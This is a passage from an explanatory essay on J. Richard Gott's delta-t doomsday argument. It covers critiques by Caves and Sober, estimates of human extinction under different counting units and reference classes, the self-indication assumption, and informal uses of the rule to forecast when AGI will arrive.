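For the second interval, Gott took the 40 earlier presidencies that had lasted longer than Clinton's had so far. The shortest was James Garfield's, at 199 days, and the longest was Franklin Roosevelt's, at 4,422. Subtracting Clinton's 127 days from each gives the limits. For the third interval, Gott also used the January handover date, the two-term limit, the small chance of its repeal, and past rates of re-election, assassination, resignation, impeachment and natural death. Clinton's actual time fell one day inside the upper limit because he served two full terms.

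All three intervals were correct, and Gott sees the narrower ones as refinements of the first. He says that anyone who knows only a thing's age can apply the formula with confidence. But the formula also gave even odds that Clinton would be gone within another 127 days, by 1 October 1993. Of the 40 earlier presidents in Gott's comparison, only Garfield had left office by that stage of his presidency. The historical record therefore suggests a chance of about 1 in 40, and the 95% interval was too wide to reveal the formula's error.

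### The dog bet

Caves, of the University of New Mexico, entered the dispute because of Ferris's profile in *The New Yorker*, which he came across in the summer of 1999. He was astonished that Gott seemed to offer a universal rule that applied regardless of what else one knew about the thing in question. By January 2000 he had written a reply.

Caves argued that Gott's intervals succeed because they are so wide, and that a real test should look at the high probabilities he gives to very long futures. *Cats* had run for 6,263 days by the end of November 1999. Under Gott's rule, it then had a one-in-five chance of running for at least another 68.6 years and a one-in-twenty chance of running for at least another 326 years. Caves thought these odds ignored changes in taste and the turnover of cast and staff over a generation. *Cats* closed within ten months, which had about a 4% chance under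 the rule. That is only one case, and Caves had picked an unusually old show.

Bettors may die before a bet on such a long future can be settled, so Caves looked for something with a shorter life. He e-mailed his department asking for details of pet dogs, received 24 replies, and put a notarized list of names, breeds and birth dates in his personnel file. For each of the six dogs more than ten years old, he offered to bet Gott $1,000 that it would not live to twice the age it was on 3 December 1999. He gave odds of 2:1 in Gott's favour, so Gott would win $2,000 for each dog that lived that long.

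By Gott's rule each dog had an even chance of doubling its age, which makes the bets very attractive:

Expected gain on one dog: ½ × $2,000 − ½ × $1,000 = $500

Expected gain on six dogs: 6 × $500 = $3,000

Gott would have lost money overall only if fewer than two dogs reached the target, which had a 7 in 64 (11%) chance of happening. Caves mistakenly gave the expected gain as $6,000 in the published version of his 2000 paper and corrected it in 2008.

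Gott declined. "I don't do bets," he said in Physics World's *Life, longevity, and a $6000 bet* (2000). He also called the bet biased, because the rule applies to a dog picked at random from the list and Caves had picked the oldest. He expected his 95% intervals to be right for about 95% of the 24 dogs. When Gott checked in April 2000, all 24 were alive and had passed their lower limits. Only two puppies, Brandy and Koko, were young enough to have a chance of outliving their upper limits, so he predicted that at least 22 of the 24 intervals would prove right.

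Caves accepted that prediction, since he thinks any sample chosen without regard to age would do about as well. He took Gott's refusal as an admission that Gott did not believe his own odds for a dog of known age. Gott could reply that he has always preferred actuarial data where they exist, and that everyone knows roughly how long dogs live. But he also wrote that the formula should work for your own dog, because your dog is unlikely to be special. Most owners know their dog's age, and a twelve-year-old dog has less than an even chance of living another twelve years.

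A 2007 *New York Times* article by John Tierney about Gott's case for space colonies helped persuade Caves to return to the subject. In May and June 2008 he contacted the owners and learned that all six dogs had died. None could have doubled its age before December 2009, so he would have won all six bets and $6,000. The chance of winning all six was 1 in 64 under Gott's rule.

### Sober's call for sharper tests

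Sober, writing in 2003, also thought the intervals were too wide to test the rule much. He argued that checking only the 95% interval is like testing whether a coin is fair by seeing whether 100 tosses give between 1 and 99 heads, since many biased coins would pass too. He called Gott's version of the doomsday argument "Gott's Line" because it treats the present as a random point on a time line. Sober considered this an empirical claim about how we come to observe things, which evidence can count against.

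Glanz (2000), in *Point, Counterpoint and the Duration of Everything*, recalled asking Gott in 1996 when the Chicago White Sox, who had last won the World Series in 1917, would win it again. Gott gave 95% odds that they would not win in the next two years but would before 5077. They won in 2005, so the prediction was correct. But Caves pointed out that the rule had given them only a 10% chance of winning by then. Giving all 30 teams an equal chance each year puts the figure at 26%. One win is too little evidence to choose between those figures, and almost any result would have fallen within the 95% interval.

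Sober proposes checking the whole distribution that Gott's assumption implies. A thing that is 50 years old, for example, should have a 20% chance of lasting between 33 and 75 more years. He applies this check to the Soviet Union, another case where Gott's prediction succeeded. Gott visited it in 1977, when by Glanz's account it was 55 years old, and predicted that it would last between 17 months and 2,145 more years. It collapsed 14 years later. Sober asks whether one in forty repressive regimes that reach the age of 50 lasts another 1,950 years, and whether one in forty barriers like the Berlin Wall, having stood for eight years, stands for more than another 312. He bets that far fewer regimes last that long and doubts that the barriers fit either, but he has no counts for either group.

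Gott cites a study of 2,256 political leaders by Henry Bienen and Nicolas van de Walle, who found that time already in power predicted future time in power better than any other variable they examined. This is better evidence for Gott than his own score of 295 out of 312, because it concerns how time in power so far relates to the prospects of individual leaders. It supports his general idea that past duration helps predict future duration, but not his exact odds.

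The evidence from biology is less favourable. Gott's rule implies that an older species will probably outlast a younger one. Sober contrasts this with data that the biologist Leigh Van Valen published in 1973, which suggest that the risk of extinction for a genus or family does not depend on how long it has existed. Van Valen proposed that species keep adapting but gain no lasting security, because their surroundings keep changing too. He called this the Red Queen hypothesis, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who must run as fast as she can to stay in the same place.

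Sober concedes that Van Valen studied genera and families, not species, and compared them only within larger groups of related organisms. Older species could still outlast younger ones across all of life if some groups have lower extinction rates than others. But we know we are mammals, and if the risk is constant among mammal species, we can't use our species' age to predict its future. Gott's forecast based on mammal lifetimes is then the better one.

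Sober says that most biologists who lacked data would go out and get some. Monton and Kierland reply that this is not very helpful. Gott already agrees that data should override his rule, and he intends it for cases where data are hard to obtain. Even where someone could collect data, Monton and Kierland see nothing wrong with using the rule in the meantime. They add that Gott does have one piece of evidence, the thing's age, and that Sober is really asking for an empirical justification of the prior.

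## What the argument says about human extinction and advanced AI

Nobody can collect statistics on human races that have died out, so a forecast for ours depends on how one sets up the calculation. Gott gets his range of 5,100 years to 7.8 million years by treating the present as a random moment in the history of *Homo sapiens*. We could instead each treat ourselves as a random human being and measure that history in births. The results differ greatly because the population has grown so much. Olum notes that about a tenth of all people ever born are alive today, although a human lifetime is less than a two-thousandth of our species' age.

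### Years, births and years lived

Gott also applied his argument to births, as Olum reports. Taking 70 billion as the number of people born so far, he calculated that between 1.8 billion and 2.7 trillion more would follow, so the current birth rate was unlikely to last another 19,000 years. Converted to years at that rate, both limits are about 400 times lower than the ones he got by counting years. The lower limit drops from 5,100 years to about 13, and more time than that has already passed since his estimate.

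In *The Doomsday Argument*, a chapter of *Anthropic Bias*, Bostrom (2002) considers births the right unit, because most people so far have lived late in our history. Starting from 60 billion births, he gets a 95% range of 1.5 billion to 2.3 trillion more births. If the population levelled off at 12 billion and people lived for 80 years, there would be 150 million births a year. Under Gott's rule, humanity would then have a 75% chance of ending within 1,200 years.

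The forum post *Doomsday Argument with Strong Self-Sampling Assumption* considers counting observations instead of years or births, and points out that many of the people born before us died very young and so made few observations. The table compares the three units. Its figures for births come from Simpson's *Apocalypse Now?* (2016), and the last row assumes, for illustration, an average past lifetime of 20 years and a future population of 8 billion.

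| Unit | Total so far | Added in the next century | Chance of extinction within a century |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years | 200,000 | 100 | 0.05% |
| Births | 100 billion | 14 billion | 12% |
| Years lived by all people | 2 trillion | 0.8 trillion | 29% |

The highest of these answers is nearly 600 times the lowest. Errors in the number of people who have ever lived matter far less. The demographer Carl Haub, whose work underlies the figure of 100 billion, had to assume birth rates for prehistory. *How many people have ever lived on earth?* estimates that the species needed about 80 births per 1,000 people a year to survive, since perhaps half of all infants died. But replacing 100 billion with Bostrom's 60 billion only raises the risk for the century from 12% to 19%.

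It makes more sense to apply the argument to births than to years, because the observers are people, and people are not spread evenly over time. *Blurring Out Cosmic Puzzles* (2014) also notes a technical advantage of using births. Monton and Roush found that this version satisfies the principle that a rational person who is certain to hold some opinion later should hold it already.

However, a limit on births doesn't limit how long humanity can last. Simpson points out that if technology let people live almost indefinitely, the birth rate could fall and humanity could last a very long time without many more births. If the argument counted years lived instead of births, those long lives would count toward the limit.

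### Who counts as one of us

Each of these counts also depends on which group is included. Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, apply the argument to nested groups such as *Homo sapiens*, the genus *Homo*, all mammals and all animals. Each group gets its own forecast, and the forecasts are more hopeful for larger groups because more of their members have already lived.

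They think the reference class problem is only apparent. One person's share of the genus is her share of the species multiplied by the species' share of the genus, so calculations using either class are consistent. The class only has to be large enough for the question. For example, a Welsh woman estimating what share of the United Kingdom's people are Welsh must treat herself as a random person from the whole United Kingdom.

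The rule's forecasts for our genus and our species are consistent, but together they surprisingly imply that most of the risk to *Homo sapiens* over the next 200,000 years is that its own descendants will replace it. The genus *Homo* is more than 2 million years old, so Gott's rule gives it at least a 91% chance of lasting that long. It gives *Homo sapiens* only a 50% chance. Both figures can be right only if there is at least a 41% chance that our species will be gone by then while other members of the genus are alive. No others exist now, so they would have to be our descendants.

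The successors might also be machines, which Gott counts as observers like us. Writing on Edge in 2015, the physicist Raphael Bousso likewise treated us as typical of all intelligent beings on Earth, human or artificial. He concluded that humans are extremely unlikely to survive for many millions of years, or to be replaced by a much larger or longer-lived civilization of thinking machines, because either would put us among the very first intelligent observers on Earth. Bousso expected humanity to die out within a million years, but thought we could not infer from the argument whether AI would be the cause.

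This should comfort people who fear a vast machine civilization only if the machines would belong to the reference class. Olum uses a thought experiment to show how much can depend on who belongs to that class. Suppose God creates ten humans in numbered rooms and tosses a coin. If it lands tails, he also creates 990 chimpanzees in further rooms. You find that you are a human in one of the first ten rooms. If you could have been a chimpanzee, you had only a 1% chance of being in one of those rooms after tails, so the coin almost certainly landed heads. If you could not have been a chimpanzee, you have learned nothing about the coin. Olum considers it absurd that the answer should depend on the mental capacities of chimpanzees.

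The same difficulty arises if we replace the chimpanzees with machines. Bousso's reasoning makes a huge population of machines improbable only if they are observers like us. It does not make a takeover by unconscious machines any less likely, and such a takeover would be one more way for human history to end early.

Simpson thinks people can safely use many reference classes, provided they do not choose them in hindsight. The small number of people born since the invention of nuclear weapons is no reason to expect few more births, because history always contains some recent landmark, and counting from it gives a small number. We also cannot see the landmarks just ahead of us, such as the arrival of strong AI. Simpson, then working in Barcelona, compares this to counting the few people between himself and the nearby Mediterranean and concluding that few people live further north.

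### When the reader supplies the prior

The physicist Brandon Carter thought of a doomsday argument before Gott but did not publish it, and the philosopher John Leslie published it in 1989. The Carter–Leslie version starts with the probabilities a person already gives to different totals for how many humans will ever live, then adjusts them for birth rank.

In Bostrom's example, someone gives a 5% chance to a total of 200 billion humans and a 95% chance to a total of 200 trillion. Anyone alive today is roughly the 60 billionth human. The chance of having exactly that rank is one in 200 billion if the total is small and one in 200 trillion if it is large, so the evidence favours the smaller total by a factor of 1,000:

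Odds before considering birth rank: 5 to 95

Odds afterwards: 5 × 1,000 to 95, or about 98% for the smaller total

Gott's rule takes its initial probabilities from the Jeffreys prior rather than from personal opinion, and it is often more optimistic than the Carter–Leslie calculation. Suppose someone puts the risk of extinction this century at 10%, and expects that if humanity survives, a thousand times as many people will live in all. The Carter–Leslie calculation raises the 10% to 99%, while Gott's rule, applied to births, gives 12%. Gott's prior includes futures of every intermediate size, which the person in this example left out. Those futures are compatible with our birth rank and do not require an imminent end.

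Gott gives another reason for the difference. He thinks humanity will probably last longer than the median intelligent species, because an observer is more likely to belong to a long-lived one. An opinion based on our own species' qualities already takes this advantage into account, and adjusting it for our early date makes it more pessimistic. He does not call that reasoning invalid, but he says that people's opinions will differ, that all of them rest on speculation, and that the Jeffreys prior is arguably the best substitute.

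Some initial estimates of the risk lead to a more hopeful result than Gott's. Someone who initially put the risk of extinction this century at one in 100,000, with the same vast future as the alternative, would raise it to about 1% after applying Leslie's argument. Leslie stressed that his argument only shifts probabilities and that humanity can shift them back by reducing the dangers. He hoped it would encourage nuclear disarmament and a warning system for meteors.

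### More people, more chances to exist

The philosopher Dennis Dieks raised an objection to this shift that Olum later developed. A species with 200 trillion members offers a thousand times as many chances to exist as one with 200 billion, so your existence favours the larger total by a factor of 1,000. Bostrom named this premise the self-indication assumption. The factor exactly cancels the effect of your birth rank, and in Bostrom's example the probability of the smaller total goes back to 5%.

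Olum tests it with a large pool of people in separate waiting rooms. An experimenter tosses a coin, then puts ten of them in numbered rooms if it lands heads and 1,000 if it lands tails. If she chooses people at random, being chosen is strong evidence for tails, and finding yourself in one of the first ten rooms brings the odds back to even. But if she had promised to include you either way, you learn nothing about the coin from being chosen, and being in one of the first ten rooms makes heads 99% likely. Olum thinks our existence is like the random choice, because nothing guaranteed that any of us would be born.

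He also describes an odd consequence of rejecting the assumption. Suppose a nearby star has a 90% chance of exploding, and we commit ourselves to a huge programme of space settlement if it does. An explosion would then place us among the earliest humans, so the doomsday argument would make the explosion less likely, and our plans would seem to have influenced the star.

Under the self-indication assumption, if two theories of the universe are otherwise equally plausible but one implies a trillion times as many observers, that theory is a trillion times more likely before anyone does an experiment. Bostrom uses this case, known as the "presumptuous philosopher", as an objection to the assumption. Olum is prepared to accept the result, though he suggests that theories may deserve less initial credence the larger the universe they describe. *Is Many Likelier than Few?* examined several arguments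 for the assumption and found them flawed or inconclusive.

Brewer and colleagues keep the doomsday argument's shift towards a smaller total number of humans. Their imaginary reasoner, Alice, treats her birth rank as part of who she is, so she could occupy only one place in human history, and a longer history gives her no extra chances to exist. They then suppose that Alice is a random draw from all N humans, which weights each possible total by 1/N and so favours smaller ones. Radford Neal's related method omits this draw and rules out only totals smaller than Alice's birth rank. Brewer and colleagues use the draw to express ignorance about which observer one is, not to describe a real lottery. The two methods differ on whether that ignorance should be assigned a probability.

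Simpson tried to accept the self-indication assumption and still keep the forecast. He points out that a universe can have more observers because it has more civilizations, without any of them being larger. In his illustration, a million balls fill an unknown number of urns of equal size, and the balls in each urn are numbered from 1. Someone draws a ball numbered 20. If each urn holds 20 balls, 50,000 of the million balls have that number, but if each holds 1,000, only 1,000 do. The draw therefore favours small urns, however many balls there are in total.

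Simpson treats people as balls and planets as urns, and obtains the same distribution as Gott's rule for births. He also has to assume how civilizations vary in size. He uses a Pareto distribution, in which small civilizations are common and very large ones are rare, and gives the minimum size a Jeffreys prior. His result therefore still depends on assuming ignorance of scale, though he makes that assumption about civilizations in general instead of ours.

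*Philosophical Implications of Inflationary Cosmology* concludes that, when we reason about civilizations in general, we should raise our estimates only for dangers that would affect civilizations everywhere. For example, we should take more seriously the possibility that exploding stars are deadlier than we think, but we should not worry more about one particular star exploding.

### Use in estimating extinction risk

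Recent work gives the argument a limited role. Brewer and colleagues call the factor of 1/N "relatively modest" and note that it has less effect on people with strong prior evidence. This is reasonable when the possible totals are similar, but in Bostrom's example the same factor raised a probability of 5% to 98%. *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards* (Beard, Rowe and Fox, 2024) reviews 67 numerical claims about 13 kinds of hazard and compares the methods for rigour, treatment of uncertainty, accessibility and usefulness to policymakers. It lists Gott's estimate as a 5% chance that humanity either ends within 5,100 years or lasts beyond 7.8 million, and only half of that 5% is a risk of early extinction.

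Simpson relies on the argument much more heavily. He puts the risk of extinction at 0.2% a year, or 13% by 2100, and gives humanity an even chance of lasting about 700 more years. He considers this only slightly more optimistic than the 19% risk by 2100 that Sandberg and Bostrom reported. That agreement is weak support for his estimate, because counting years instead of births would have given him a risk of about 0.04% by 2100.

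Mogensen makes a related argument about existential risk in *Doomsday rings twice*. He starts from the idea that any given person is very unlikely to be among the most important people who will ever live. He argues that this idea, combined with some plausible assumptions about our period of history, should make us more confident that humanity will die out within a few hundred years. His argument concerns our influence on the future as well as our position in time.

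Bostrom rejects Gott's version of the argument as applied to humanity because it ignores other evidence. For example, someone whose gang has explosives ready to destroy Stonehenge tonight should not use the monument's age to estimate how long it will last. Gott could limit his rule to cases where we have no other relevant information, but then it would not apply to our species, about which we know a great deal. Gott is right that we have no records of other intelligent species, but Bostrom's objection does not require them, since we can study nuclear arsenals and the frequency of asteroid impacts without them. Bostrom thinks Leslie's version also fails, for different reasons.

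Our long past is some evidence that the natural risk of extinction is low. If nature had posed a constant extinction risk of one in 10,000 a year, our species would have had only about two chances in a billion of surviving for 200,000 years. This inference needs care, because nobody would be here to make it if we had died out. It also doesn't extend to dangers that did not exist for most of that time. Olum writes that it hardly matters how long people lived before they acquired the means to destroy themselves, because the danger comes from having those means without good safeguards.

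Restarting the clock when a new danger appears does not solve the problem. Nuclear weapons were 81 years old in 2026, so Gott's rule gives a 55% chance that the nuclear age will end within a century, but the rule does not distinguish between disarmament and extinction. Simpson would also object that 1945 is a landmark chosen in hindsight.

Olum thinks a sensible forecast should have two peaks, because we may die out or lose our technology fairly soon, but if we do not, we may well colonize the Galaxy and then survive for a very long time. Gott's rule has no second peak, since the probability it gives to each duration falls steadily as the duration increases.

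### When advanced AI will arrive

A few people have used Gott's rule, mostly informally, to predict when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive. AGI means AI that can match humans across almost all intellectual work. One contributor to an online discussion counted from 1956, when AI became a field of research, and gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving within 62 years. They then counted researchers instead of years. If the field doubled every five years, the chance would reach 50% after one doubling and 75% after two, so AGI would probably arrive by about 2030. Another contributor objected that the rule would give roughly the same answer for any awaited event if the count started in the last century.

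AI research is 70 years old in 2026, and the rule gives a 12.5% chance that the wait for AGI will end within ten years. The chance is 42% if we count from 2012, when the current wave of deep learning began. Simpson's warning about landmarks applies to 2012, which looks like a natural starting point only because of what happened afterwards. The wait could also end if people abandon the research, so both figures are upper limits on the chance of AGI itself.

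Neither figure reflects what AI can already do or how fast it is improving. Gott prefers data where they exist, and anyone forecasting AI in 2026 has far more evidence than the age of the field.
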